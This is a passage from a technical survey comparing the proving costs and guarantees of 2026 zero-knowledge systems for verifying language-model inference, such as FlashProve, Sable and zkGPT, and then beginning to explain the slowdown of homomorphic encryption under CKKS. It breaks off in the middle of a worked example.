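The standard way of computing the blends often takes about four field multiplications per entry. Qu and colleagues reduced this to roughly one field addition per entry by skipping the zeros that pad each dimension to a power of two and by reusing products, since a 16-bit entry can take only about 65,536 different values. On one thread, the time to prove the product of a 32 by 768 matrix and a 768 by 3,072 matrix fell from 0.25 to 0.037 seconds. For all the weight-matrix products in GPT-2, it fell from 9.8 to 1.5 seconds. The original 9.8 seconds was about 3 per cent of the 319.6 seconds that the whole proof took on one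 thread before optimisation, whereas matrix products take up most of the time in ordinary inference.

### The cost of each entry

In the 1,024-token example, proving the product would take no more GPU time than computing it if the prover spent no more time on each entry than inference spends on 683 multiply-adds, but provers can reach that limit very quickly.

zkGPT's commitments use an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them. The prover multiplies a fixed point by each entry and adds up the results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different set of entries with the same total. The points have coordinates in a 254-bit field. On a processor with 32-bit integer units, each such number fills eight words, so multiplying two of them takes 64 word multiplications, even before reducing the result modulo $p$. Adding two points takes about 11 field multiplications, or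 some 700 word multiplications. One point addition per entry would therefore exceed the allowance. A small entry might need only one, but a full-size field element typically needs more than a dozen.

These word multiplications are also slower than the ones in inference. A GPU gets most of its speed on language models from units that multiply matrices of 16-bit, 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, and large-field arithmetic can't make full use of them. This also affects comparisons between proof systems. zkLLM, which runs on an NVIDIA A100 GPU, proved a GPT-2 run in 15.8 seconds, against 21.8 seconds for zkGPT on a 16-core CPU. Qu and colleagues put the A100's computing power at 30 times the CPU's and conclude that zkGPT uses its hardware far better. But their figure for the A100, 312 trillion operations a second, is its rate for 16-bit matrix products. Its ordinary 32-bit floating-point rate is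 19.5 trillion, so the A100's advantage for a prover is probably much smaller than 30 times.

Large field elements also take up more memory. The 25.2 million entries fill 25 MB at one byte each, but 805 MB as 32-byte field elements, and the prover needs further tables for each step of the proof. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured peak of 240.5 GB when zkGPT proved 64 tokens of GPT-2, whose weights take up about half a gigabyte. Moving that much data can take longer than calculating with it.

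### Lookups for everything else

A finite field has no direct way to round, divide or take an exponential. Older systems imitated these operations with hundreds or thousands of additions and multiplications each. Newer ones let the prover supply the answer and prove only that it is right. To show that $z$ is $x/y$ rounded to the nearest whole number, for instance, the prover shows that

$$y(2z-1) \le 2x < y(2z+1).$$

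For $17/5$, the answer 3 passes because $25 \le 34 < 35$, while 4 fails because 35 is more than 34. Square roots have a similar test.

The inequalities themselves need proof, since numbers that wrap round have no natural order. Here the prover uses a lookup argument, which shows that a set of secret values all appear in a public table. If a difference appears in a table of the numbers from 0 to $t$, it isn't negative. For exponentials, the table holds every possible input with its rounded result. Range tables can have more than $2^{32}$ rows, so Qu and colleagues use a lookup argument called Lasso, which splits a large structured table into small ones. For $m$ lookups in a table of $n$ rows split into $c$ parts, the main cost is committing to

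$$3cm + c\,n^{1/c}$$

field elements. With $2^{32}$ rows and two parts, that is six elements per lookup plus a fixed 131,072.

In the 1,024-token example, the prover has to round the product's 4.2 million outputs. Each rounding needs two lookups, one for each side of the inequality, so the prover commits to about 50 million elements, twice the number of entries in all three matrices. Attention adds more work, because a layer with 32 attention heads has 16.8 million attention scores, each needing a rounding and an exponential. Doubling the text length roughly quadruples the number of scores.

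zkGPT reduces the cost by merging consecutive calculations so that one rounding replaces two or three. It also merges many layers of the calculation into a few wide ones, so that more threads can work at once. The following table gives its proving times for GPT-2 on 32 threads, with both methods and with one of them switched off.

| Part of the proof | Both methods | Without merged roundings | Without merged layers |
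|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to intermediate values | 0.8 s | 1.5 s | 0.8 s |
| Layer-by-layer sumchecks | 5.7 s | 6.0 s | 20.3 s |
| Combining the claims | 3.2 s | 3.3 s | 3.1 s |
| Lookups | 12.1 s | 22.4 s | 12.3 s |
| Total | 21.8 s | 33.2 s | 36.5 s |

Lookups take 55 per cent of the optimised time. Most of the work in Lasso, the lookup argument, is committing, so the 0.8 seconds in the first row probably understates the time spent on commitments. The proofs also seem to cover only 32 tokens. At that length, merging removes about 30 per cent of the roundings in attention. The paper's formula implies that it would remove about 64 per cent for GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, so the method should help more on longer texts.

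### Whether a simpler activation function would help

Jo (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML*, argues that designers cannot reduce the main work of proving a lookup by exploiting the fact that activation functions are often smooth, symmetrical or close to a simple polynomial.

The argument applies to "one-hot" lookups, in the style of the Shout system. To look up the fourth row of an eight-row table, the prover commits to the list 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. It then proves that multiplying this list by the table's values, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives the claimed output. The work per lookup depends on which rows the prover reads and how long the lists are. It doesn't depend on the table's values, which are public, so a lookup takes as much work for a smooth function as for a table of random numbers of the same size. A function's structure can reduce only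 the work of handling the table itself, which the prover does once per proof.

Jo argues, under further assumptions, that this one-off overhead remains minor in deep models. The model must be a transformer that normalises values before each sub-layer, as most current ones do. Normalisation divides by the values' standard deviation $\sigma$, so a very small $\sigma$ magnifies earlier rounding errors. If $\sigma$ stays above some floor on typical inputs, one fixed precision is enough at every depth, and the prover's work grows nearly in proportion to the number of layers. An unusual input with a tiny $\sigma$ could move the integer model's answer away from the original's, although the proof would still be valid for the integer model.

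The paper is a single-author preprint, but it includes measurements on two independent proof systems, EZKL and Jolt Atlas. Designers also have more freedom than the principle's title suggests. Jo cut the proving time without changing any output by shortening the committed addresses, which determine how long the lists are. Designers can also reduce the number of lookups, as zkGPT does by merging roundings. A simpler function might still help if the prover could check it with a few multiplications and no table.

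### Splitting one proof into twelve

Sanjaya and colleagues found that adding processor cores hardly speeds up proofs, even though proofs consist of huge numbers of similar operations. They ran zkGPT on a 192-core machine with a 64-token input and compared it with zkComposer, their own version, which splits the proof into 12 parts.

| Threads | zkGPT, one proof | zkComposer, 12 linked proofs | Speedup |
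|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 160.5 s | 55.9 s | 2.87 |
| 32 | 146.9 s | 41.7 s | 3.52 |
| 64 | 141.1 s | 33.4 s | 4.22 |
| 128 | 142.9 s | 30.6 s | 4.66 |
| 192 | 147.7 s | 30.6 s | 4.83 |

Using 12 times as many threads shortened the single proof by only 8 per cent. The team attributes this to the extra threads waiting for data from memory. Fiat–Shamir also limits parallel work because each random number depends on all the earlier messages, so the prover can't start on one layer until it has finished the layer before it in the proof.

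zkComposer cuts GPT-2 into its 12 transformer blocks. The prover runs the model, commits to the values that pass from each block to the next, and then proves all the blocks at the same time. Two neighbouring proofs share one commitment, which serves as the output of the first block and the input of the second. As the commitment is binding, the prover cannot use different values in the two proofs. Random masks keep the shared values secret. The extra commitments add only 1 to 3 per cent to the proving time.

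The model takes 94.55 milliseconds to produce its response on this machine, so splitting the proof cuts the proving time from about 1,560 times the model's running time to about 320 times. Both ratios may be higher than a busy service would see, because the proving times include committing to the weights, which a provider could do in advance. Including that step probably also explains part of the gap between the team's 147.7 seconds for zkGPT and the 21.8 seconds that Qu and colleagues reported for a shorter input.

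The prover can split the text as well as the model. With 256 tokens and 48 parts, zkComposer was 6.84 times as fast as zkGPT. But using more parts requires more commitments and leaves fewer threads for each part, so with 64 tokens, proving was slower with 24 parts than with 12. If memory is scarce, the prover can work through the 12 blocks one at a time. That cut peak memory from 240.5 GB to 31.9 GB, which fits on a single large GPU, but took nearly twice as long as zkGPT's single proof.

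### Curves, hashes and the size of the proof

The two main ways to build commitments use elliptic curves and hash functions. With hash functions, the prover lengthens the data with an error-correcting code, hashes the result piece by piece, and then hashes the hashes until only one is left. To open the commitment, the prover reveals pieces at random positions, with the hashes that link each piece to the final one.

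| | Elliptic-curve commitments | Hash-based commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Prover time | Point additions on large numbers for every entry | Encoding and hashing, often much faster, with numbers that can fit in one 32-bit word |
| Proof size | From under a kilobyte to hundreds of kilobytes | Usually hundreds of kilobytes to many megabytes |
| Effect of a large quantum computer | A prover could forge proofs | No known break, given long enough hashes |

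Both families contain many designs. zkGPT uses an elliptic-curve scheme called Hyrax. Its prover's time grows with the number of entries $N$, while its proof size and checking time grow with $\sqrt N$. PlonK, a general-purpose system usually built on elliptic curves, has smaller proofs that take little computation to check. In 2022, a16z crypto estimated that checking one on the Ethereum blockchain takes about 290,000 gas, Ethereum's unit of computation, compared with 5 million for StarkWare's hash-based proofs.

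Hash-based systems need extra work to keep the weights secret, since opening a commitment reveals pieces of the encoded data. The company Succinct says this extra work can be small, and Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, puts the overhead of Succinct's VEIL compiler at about 3 per cent of prover time. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new arguments that had not been peer-reviewed, although Succinct used Claude to check the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean.

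The quantum threat is less urgent for proofs than for encryption, because an eavesdropper can store an encrypted prompt today and decrypt it decades later, while a customer who checks a proof today only needs forgery to be impossible today. Hyrax's commitment to the weights also hides them from a quantum computer, because it contains no usable information about them without the provider's random value. A regulator who wants to rely on stored proofs for many years has more reason to ask for proofs based on hashes, or at least for reliable dates on the proofs.

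A smaller proof often takes longer to make. In the GPT-2 tests by Qu and colleagues, the smallest proof was 7.8 KB and came from ZKML, a PlonK-style system, but it took 4,026 seconds to produce and 12.1 seconds to check. zkGPT's proof was 101 KB and took 21.8 seconds to produce and 0.35 seconds to check. A larger proof doesn't guarantee a faster prover, though. An interactive system by Lu and colleagues needed 112.3 seconds and 2.24 GB of communication. zkComposer has a tradeoff between proof size and proving time within one system. On 256 tokens, going from 12 parts to 48 shortened proving from 100.4 to 88.5 seconds, but increased the proof size from 336 KB to 2,059 KB and the checking time from 0.35 to 2.9 seconds.

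Recursion lets a prover make a large proof quickly and shrink it afterwards. The prover writes a second proof that the first one passes the verifier's checks, and sends the customer only the second. Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, use this method for a model made of $M$ operations on $n\times n$ matrices. The prover's time grows with $Mn^2$, while the proof size and checking time grow only with $\log(Mn)$. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies recursion to a version of DeepSeek and gets proofs of constant size. *NANOZK*, which covers the layer-by-layer system discussed earlier, instead describes one constant-size proof for each layer, so a deeper model needs more proofs.

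How far to shrink a proof depends on who has to store and check it. Blockchains charge a fee for every byte and every step of the check, so it can be worthwhile to spend extra minutes proving to get a smaller proof. A chatbot's customer can more easily accept a large one. FlashProve's proofs are 18.78 MB for a 1,024-token request and take 17 seconds to check on 24 CPU threads, or 21 seconds on one. The download would take less time than the check on an ordinary broadband connection.

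## What proving a language model's answer costs in 2026

Anthropic released FlashProve, with open code, on 2 November 2026. The company's Frontier Red Team built the prototype with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, it proved about 110 tokens a second on one H100 GPU. In its announcement, Anthropic mentions uses from consumer products to "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026). Which of these uses are realistic depends largely on what a proof costs.

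### How FlashProve spreads its work

Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model. Some of its layers contain 128 alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router sends each token to one of them. Each token therefore uses only about 16 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. Inference multiplies only by these active parameters. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that the prover's work also grows with the number of active parameters rather than the total.

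The provider's 39-minute commitment to the weights covers only a limited number of proofs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a competing proof system, puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch. The limit exists because FlashProve's commitment has to keep the weights hidden, and each proof presumably uses up some of the randomness that hides them. One GPU would take nearly five years to reach the limit, but a provider with 1,000 GPUs making proofs would reach it in about 42 hours. The provider would then have to commit again and send its customers a new fingerprint.

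The 200 GB of 4-bit weights don't fit in the GPU's 80 GB of memory, so they stay in the host computer's main memory and the GPU loads one layer-sized segment at a time. Help Net Security puts the main memory needed at about 290 GB, and Solberg at about 260 GB. Including the GPU's memory, the total is less than twice the size of the weights, compared with hundreds of times for the systems Cao and colleagues tested.

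Once a segment of weights is on the GPU, it can serve a whole batch of finished requests. Razzaq quotes speeds for three batch sizes from the performance guide in FlashProve's repository. Every request has 1,024 tokens, so the times below follow from those speeds.

| Requests per batch | Tokens per second | Time for the batch | GPU time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 | 59 s | 59 s |
| 24 | 111.2 | 221–226 s | 9.3 s |
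| 64 | 123.3 | about 530 s | 8.3 s |

The guide warns that batches of 64 are unreliable on 80 GB cards.

A straight line through the first two rows gives about 52 seconds per batch plus 7 seconds per request, which predicts the third row to within about 5 per cent. The weights probably account for most of the fixed 52 seconds. In a single request, each expert receives only about eight tokens on average, but sumcheck must still process the expert's whole weight matrix. With 24 requests, the same pass covers about 190 tokens. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, measured a similar pattern in proofs of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The time to open the commitments to the fixed weights stayed nearly constant as inputs grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens, while the work on intermediate values increased.

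Larger batches therefore can't help much more. If the line holds, FlashProve's speed on this GPU levels off at about 145 tokens a second.

Because of the fixed work, the number of active parameters seems to be a good guide to proving time only when many tokens share the work on the weights. Solberg proved 4,096 tokens of two models of similar total size. Qwen3-32B uses all its parameters for every token, while Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture of experts that uses 3.3 billion. The proofs took 121.8 and 84.7 seconds respectively, so cutting the active parameters to a tenth saved only 30 per cent of the time. Quadrupling the number of tokens in the Qwen3-30B-A3B proof only slightly more than doubled its time.

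Batching makes customers wait longer. A customer whose request is in a batch of 24 may have to wait for the batch to fill, then waits nearly four minutes for the proof and needs another 17 seconds to check it. Proving the request alone would give her a checked answer in about 76 seconds, but it takes more than six times as much GPU time per request.

### FlashProve against prefill and decode

Anthropic ran the same model on eight H100s with vLLM, using 8-bit floating-point numbers. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM across its runs, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load tested. The ratio of 72 implies a baseline of

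$$110 \times 72 \approx 7{,}900\ \text{tokens per second per GPU},$$

or about 63,000 for all eight. The ratio of 94 implies about 10,300 per GPU. The two ratios differ because vLLM is more efficient when it is busier.

These speeds confirm Ticong's report that the comparison is with prefill. In each decoding step, the eight GPUs may have to read all 400 GB of 8-bit weights, which takes at least 15 milliseconds. To write 63,000 tokens a second, they would have to decode about 950 requests at once, even if reading the saved results took no time. Prefill at 7,900 tokens a second per GPU needs about 260 trillion operations a second, roughly 13 per cent of an H100's maximum rate for 8-bit numbers. A better-tuned baseline could well be faster, which would raise the ratio.

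The overhead is much lower relative to decode. NVIDIA reports that eight of its newer B200 GPUs can generate over 1,000 tokens a second for one Maverick user, or about 125 per GPU. FlashProve proves 110 tokens a second, which is almost as fast. H100s would decode more slowly than B200s, so on equal hardware, proving a token might take less GPU time than generating it for a single user.

Providers usually serve many users at once. If eight H100s decode for 256 users at the same time, reading the weights limits them to roughly 2,100 tokens a second per GPU. The table below uses NVIDIA's figure and two assumed speeds below that limit. The request has an 824-token prompt and a 200-token reply, which together fill FlashProve's 1,024-token window. The proof takes 9.3 GPU-seconds, and prefill runs at 7,900 tokens a second.

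| Decoding speed per GPU | Proof against decode alone, per token | Proof against the whole request |
|---|---|---|
| 125 tokens/s (one user, B200) | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 tokens/s (assumed) | 9 | 31 |
| 2,000 tokens/s (assumed) | 18 | 46 |

For a short chat on a busy server, proofs would therefore cost the provider perhaps 30 to 45 times as much as the inference itself, instead of 72 to 94 times. The ratio would be closer to 72 for a request that is nearly all prompt, such as classifying a document in one word.

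### Sable, with decode measured on the same GPU

The same comparison needs no assumed speeds for Solberg's Sable, from the company MoonMath.ai, because Solberg measured proving, prefill and decode on one type of GPU, the NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000. His main test model was Qwen2.5-32B, which uses all its 32.5 billion parameters for every token.

Sable calculates in a field of 31-bit numbers, so each one fits in a single machine word. But sums in a language model can get close to the size of the field, and a sum that wraps round could let a false claim pass. Solberg therefore sets bounds on every intermediate result, and the proof has to show that the results stay within them. For a 16,384-token text, the prover commits to about 600 billion numbers and makes about 700 billion lookups. The numbers don't fit in memory, so the prover goes through the model layer by layer and recomputes values it would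 otherwise have to store.

One 4,096-token sequence takes 92.5 seconds to prove. Four such sequences in one proof take 253 seconds, and a single sequence of 16,384 tokens takes 398 seconds. At Solberg's GPU price of $2.50 an hour, the first proof costs 6.4 cents. These times exclude about 24 minutes of one-time compiling on each new machine.

Solberg reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times relative to his own engine for running the integer model, and about 90 times relative to SGLang, a fast serving engine comparable to vLLM. The second figure is very close to FlashProve's but uses a different baseline. For a single user, SGLang took 0.46 seconds to process the prompt (prefill) and about 0.6 seconds to generate the last 15 tokens of a 16-token reply, so slow decoding makes up more than half of Solberg's baseline. Relative to prefill alone, the same proof has an overhead of about 200 times.

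The table below gives the ratios calculated from Solberg's measurements. In every row except the first, the baseline is SGLang with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

| Baseline | One 4,096-token sequence per proof | Four sequences per proof |
|---|---|---|
| Solberg's integer engine, prompt and 16 reply tokens | 50 | 45 |
| Prefill alone | 200 | 140 |
| Decode for one user | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Decode for 32 users | 12 | 8 |
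| Whole request, 4,096-token prompt and 512-token reply, 32 users | 74 | 51 |

The last row is the most useful for a provider. It assumes that the slightly longer text takes the same proving time per token, and its figure is not far above the estimate of 30 to 45 for FlashProve. The figures range from 0.4 to 200 for the same prover on the same GPU, almost entirely because the baselines differ.

FlashProve's 72 to 94 should be compared with Sable's 140 to 200, since both are ratios against prefill. FlashProve has the lower overhead, and only its proofs hide the weights. But the models and GPUs differ, and Sable's texts were at least four times as long. Solberg also divides each system's proving time by the number of tokens and active parameters, which gives 0.56 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for FlashProve and 0.48 to 0.75 for Sable on Qwen2.5-32B. By this measure, the two are about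 equally fast.

His figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are much worse, at 3.4 to 6.3 picoseconds. Most of FlashProve's apparent advantage on mixtures of experts could come from proving 24 requests together, since its time for a single request works out at about 3.6 picoseconds.

### What a passing proof covers

FlashProve's main benchmark checks one token per request, the one that the integer model ranks highest after everything else in the window. A customer who needs the whole reply checked has to ask for it, and Ticong warns that a proof about some positions doesn't authenticate the rest of the text. Checking the whole reply hardly changes the cost, because the prover has to process the whole window either way.

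Checking every token runs into the rounding problem that kept any of Anthropic's 192 floating-point replies from matching the integer model throughout. According to Solberg, FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original give different most likely next tokens at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. If these differences were independent and occurred at the lower rate, about one 200-token reply in 1.3 million would match throughout. The rate is probably lower on models' own replies than on encyclopaedia text like that used in this test, but even at 1 per cent, only about one such reply in eight would match.

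A provider can get round this by loosening the check. FlashProve has an optional policy that accepts tokens other than the integer model's top-ranked one, within limits the user sets. The proof then shows that the reply is plausible under the committed model, but not that the model generated it. If the limits are generous, text from a cheaper model might also pass, since related models often rank the same words highly. Anthropic only scored the 192 replies and did not run full cryptographic verification on them.

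The other way is to serve the integer model itself. With 32 users, Solberg's integer engine decodes at 79 per cent of SGLang's speed and takes 2.7 times as long for prefill, so a whole request needs about 1.7 times as much GPU time. The extra time is small compared with the time a proof takes, but the provider must spend it on every request it might later have to prove, even if it proves only a few. Some of the slowdown comes from untuned software, so it should shrink.

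The integer model is also slightly less accurate. Here are Solberg's results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Version | Perplexity above the 16-bit original | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | GSM8K (school maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 0.7% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| Sable's integer model | 8.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

Higher precision would recover some of the loss, but it makes proofs slower. Storing some of the numbers used in attention at 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37 per cent of the perplexity gap. Solberg's cost model predicts that proofs would then take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.7 times as long at 16,384. An overhead ratio is therefore incomplete without the accuracy of the model it was measured on. Anthropic reports how often FlashProve's integer model disagrees with the original, but does not report results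 on tasks like these.

Some of FlashProve's other limits look like choices made for a prototype. It requires deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely token, while most chat services pick at random among the likely tokens. Sable can prove random choices by deriving them from a seed that includes a number supplied by the customer, without measurably changing proving time. Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should have, whereas FlashProve accepts a reply that the provider cut short as valid.

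The limit of 1,024 tokens may be harder to lift, because attention takes more work per token on longer texts. Sable took 57 per cent longer on one text of 16,384 tokens than on four texts with the same total length. When Solberg tried a text of 32,000 tokens, the prover ran out of memory on a 96 GB GPU. Nobody has shown that FlashProve's overhead would stay below 100 on the long conversations and documents that customers send. FlashProve also works only on mixture-of-experts models, according to Infobae.

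Sable's proofs reveal a little about the model's weights, and after about 19,000 proofs a reader could reconstruct them. This rules Sable out for companies that keep their weights secret, but not for models whose weights are already public. The proofs are also large, at 135 MiB for a 4,096-token text, though one processor core can check such a proof in 19 seconds. Solberg plans to shrink and mask the proofs with recursion. He estimates that proving the verifier's hashing would add 3 to 6 per cent to the proving time, but the recursive system is not finished and his estimate leaves out some of the verifier's arithmetic.

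FlashProve's team used Lean to check that the protocol is sound and hides the weights. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in Lean, and the fast C++ verifier gave the same result on every test proof, but the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match exactly. The prover has no formal checks. A faulty prover would be unlikely to get false answers past a correct verifier, but it could leak the weights. The time a proof takes could also leak them, a risk that Anthropic acknowledges but did not address in this version. The repository describes the software as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial Claude services. A production version might well be slower, because the prover could need extra work to hide its timing.

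### VerInf, DeepProve and the other provers of 2026

VerInf is the only other system with a reported time for Maverick. According to Anthropic's report, as relayed by Infobae, VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens. That is about 51 seconds per token, more than 5,000 times as long as FlashProve's 9 milliseconds. But VerInf's figure appears to be for a single text, and FlashProve takes 59 seconds for a single request of about that length. On that comparison, FlashProve is roughly 900 times as fast, and batching accounts for the remaining factor of six. VerInf's figure comes from the developer of a competing system, and different hardware may explain part of the gap.

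*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system of the same name for complete language-model inference. Lagrange Labs has published the system's code. It proves a whole generated sequence at once instead of proving the growing text again for every new token. Xia and colleagues list its peak speeds on servers without GPUs as 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

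DeepProve's proving time grows almost in proportion to model size between GPT-2 and Gemma 3, which has 2.2 times as many parameters and takes twice as long per token. The documentation in the *DeepProve* repository describes proving time as growing more slowly than model size. By Xia and colleagues' figures, DeepProve needs 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token on GPT-2, at most a twofold improvement on the earlier zkGPT, which needed about 0.68 on a different processor. Lagrange Labs advertises proofs up to 60 times as fast as the previous state of the art, so that figure must come from a comparison with a slower system. Outsiders can settle the question by running the code.

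*OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds proofs out of reusable operators. This modular design should make it easier to support a new model, because designers can recombine existing operators instead of writing a new proof system. Tokens per second doesn't measure this benefit, which a provider that replaces its model every few months might value as much as speed.

NanoZK's 68 seconds per block is only a projection, but the design allows many machines to work at once. As in zkComposer, the prover first fixes the values that pass between layers and can then prove the layers in any order. For a 12-layer model, *NANOZK* describes 14 separate proofs, including one for the input step and one for the output step. Using 14 machines might cut the wait from nearly 14 minutes to little more than one, but the total computation would stay the same. The verifier takes about 22 milliseconds to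 check all 12 layers one after another.

The start-up Attestable announced $20 million in funding on 11 August and reported speeds of 53 to 77 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, in texts of up to 16,000 tokens. Xia and colleagues give the lower speed for a batch of one, with proofs of 4.4 to 7.9 MiB. If the model uses all its 31 billion parameters for every token, these speeds correspond to 0.42 to 0.61 picoseconds per parameter per token.

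Attestable's speed looks more plausible now than it must have in August, because FlashProve and Sable, whose code anyone can run, fall in nearly the same range. A plausible speed isn't evidence of security, though, since a prover can be fast because it leaves out checks that soundness depends on. As noze points out, Attestable has not named its proof system or published a soundness analysis, and it calls its own benchmarks alpha results. Until it also releases its code, no outsider can confirm the speed or tell whether the verifier would reject a false answer.

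The table compares the systems with published or reported speeds. The second-to-last column gives the proving time in picoseconds per active parameter per token.

| System | Model and hardware | Tokens in one proof run | What the proof covers | Speed | Picoseconds | Basis of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, one H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | One token per request by default, or every reply token; hides the weights | 110 tokens/s | 0.56 | Measured by its developers; public code |
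| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, one RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 to 16,384 | The whole reply, with random choices and stopping; does not hide the weights | 41–65 tokens/s | 0.48–0.75 | Measured by its developer; public code |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,000 | – | 0.02 tokens/s | about 3,200 | Reported by Anthropic |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 270M, CPU servers | A whole generated sequence | Every generated token | Up to 2.9 and 1.4 tokens/s | about 2,800 and 2,600 | Measured by its developers; public code |
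| NanoZK | One block of GPT-2's width | – | One layer per proof | 68 s per block | – | Projection |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | Up to 16,000 | Unclear without a published protocol | 53–77 tokens/s | 0.42–0.61 | Company claim; no public code |

DeepProve looks thousands of times slower than FlashProve on the picosecond measure, but much of that gap must come from hardware, since DeepProve's figures are for CPUs. Small models also do badly on this measure, because the prover still has to handle their attention scores, rounding and vocabulary, and that work is divided by fewer parameters. The measure is therefore reasonable for comparing FlashProve, Sable and Attestable, which ran models with 16 to 33 billion active parameters on recent GPUs, but it can't show how DeepProve would perform on a model of that size.

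## Why computing on encrypted data is slow

Homomorphic encryption turns every addition and multiplication in the model into an operation on very large polynomials. Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026), in *FHECore*, put the slowdown at two to five orders of magnitude, even for simple functions.

*Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (Kun, 2026) reports that a three-layer network that detects card fraud takes 0.5 milliseconds on readable data and 2 seconds on encrypted data, or 4,000 times as long, on one CPU thread. These times exclude creating and uploading the keys, which happens only once. The network is an easier case than a language model because its input fits in a single ciphertext and it is too shallow to need bootstrapping, the slow step that refreshes a ciphertext.

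### Many numbers in one polynomial

Most encrypted language models use CKKS (Cheon-Kim-Kim-Song), a scheme for approximate arithmetic. The customer's device packs a list of numbers into one polynomial, whose values at certain fixed points are the numbers on the list. Adding or multiplying two such polynomials adds or multiplies their values at every point, so one operation handles the whole list. A polynomial with 65,536 coefficients has 32,768 slots, each holding one number.

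The device scales the polynomial up and rounds it, so that its coefficients are whole numbers. These wrap round at a modulus $Q$, as the numbers in a proof do at $p$. To encrypt a packed polynomial $m$, the device picks a random polynomial $c_1$ and a small random error $e$, and computes $c_0$ so that

$$c_0 + c_1 s = m + e,$$

where $s$ is the secret key, also a polynomial. The ciphertext is the pair $(c_0, c_1)$. The device can decrypt it by computing the left-hand side, which gives $m$ with a tiny error. Without $s$, the pair looks random.

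The server can add, multiply, and rotate ciphertexts. A rotation shifts every value in a ciphertext by the same number of slots, for example turning (1, 2, 3, 4) into (2, 3, 4, 1). The server can't read the values, so its choice of operation can't depend on them.

A CKKS ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row, because each one shrinks its modulus. Suppose the scale is 1,000, so that 1,500 stands for 1.5 and 2,250 for 2.25. Their product, 3,375,000, has a scale of a million, so the server divides it by 1,000 to get 3,375, which stands for 3.375. This division also shrinks the modulus by a factor of 1,000. A ciphertext's level is the number of multiplications in a row it has left, and at level 0 the server has to bootstrap. The depth of a calculation is the number of levels it uses.

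### From 2 bytes to 750

With 65,536 coefficients and a 1,500-bit modulus, the two polynomials of a ciphertext take up

$$\frac{2 \times 65{,}536 \times 1{,}500}{8} \approx 24.6\ \text{million bytes}.$$

A ciphertext that holds 32,768 numbers uses 750 bytes for each, compared with 2 bytes for an ordinary 16-bit number. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, represents each token with 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token prompt would fill 125 ciphertexts and take up about 3.1 GB instead of 8.2 MB. A ciphertext is the same size even if it holds only one useful number.

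These parameters are typical examples. Attacks get easier as the modulus grows relative to the number of coefficients. For 128-bit security, where the best known attacks need about $2^{128}$ operations, 65,536 coefficients allow a total modulus of roughly 1,750 bits, and halving the number of coefficients roughly halves that limit. The server needs some of those bits for temporary calculations, which leaves about 1,500 for the ciphertext. A designer who wants more levels can double the number of coefficients, but then every operation takes more than twice as long.

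Ciphertexts shrink as they lose levels, and operations on them get faster. Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026), in *Cachemir*, a system for encrypted text generation, measured these times on an NVIDIA A100 GPU:

| Operation on 32,768 slots | Level 1 | Level 7 | Level 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two ciphertexts | 0.010 ms | 0.013 ms | 0.035 ms |
| Multiply a ciphertext by readable numbers | 0.066 ms | 0.158 ms | 0.179 ms |
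| Multiply two ciphertexts | 0.223 ms | 0.460 ms | 0.817 ms |
| Rotate a ciphertext | 0.164 ms | 0.301 ms | 0.608 ms |
| Bootstrap a ciphertext to this level | 51 ms | 85 ms | 126 ms |

### One matrix times one vector

Suppose the server wants to multiply its own readable matrix $M$ by an encrypted vector $x$, where

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&0&1\\0&1&3&2\\2&0&1&1\\1&1&0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(1,2,3,4).$$

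The obvious method goes row by row. Multiplying the first row by $x$, slot by slot, gives (1, 4, 0, 4). The answer is the sum of these numbers, but they are in different slots. The server rotates the ciphertext by two places and adds it to the original, then rotates the result by one place and adds again, which puts the sum, 9, in every slot. Four rows need eight rotations. To combine the four answers, the server multiplies each result by a mask with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and this multiplication uses a second level.

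Packing the matrix by its diagonals avoids adding across slots. Each diagonal wraps round at the edge of the matrix, and the server multiplies it by a rotated copy of $x$:

| Diagonal of $M$ | Rotated copy of $x$ | Product |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 3, 8) |
| (2, 3, 1, 1) | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (4, 9, 4, 1) |
| (0, 2, 2, 1) | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (0, 8, 2, 2) |
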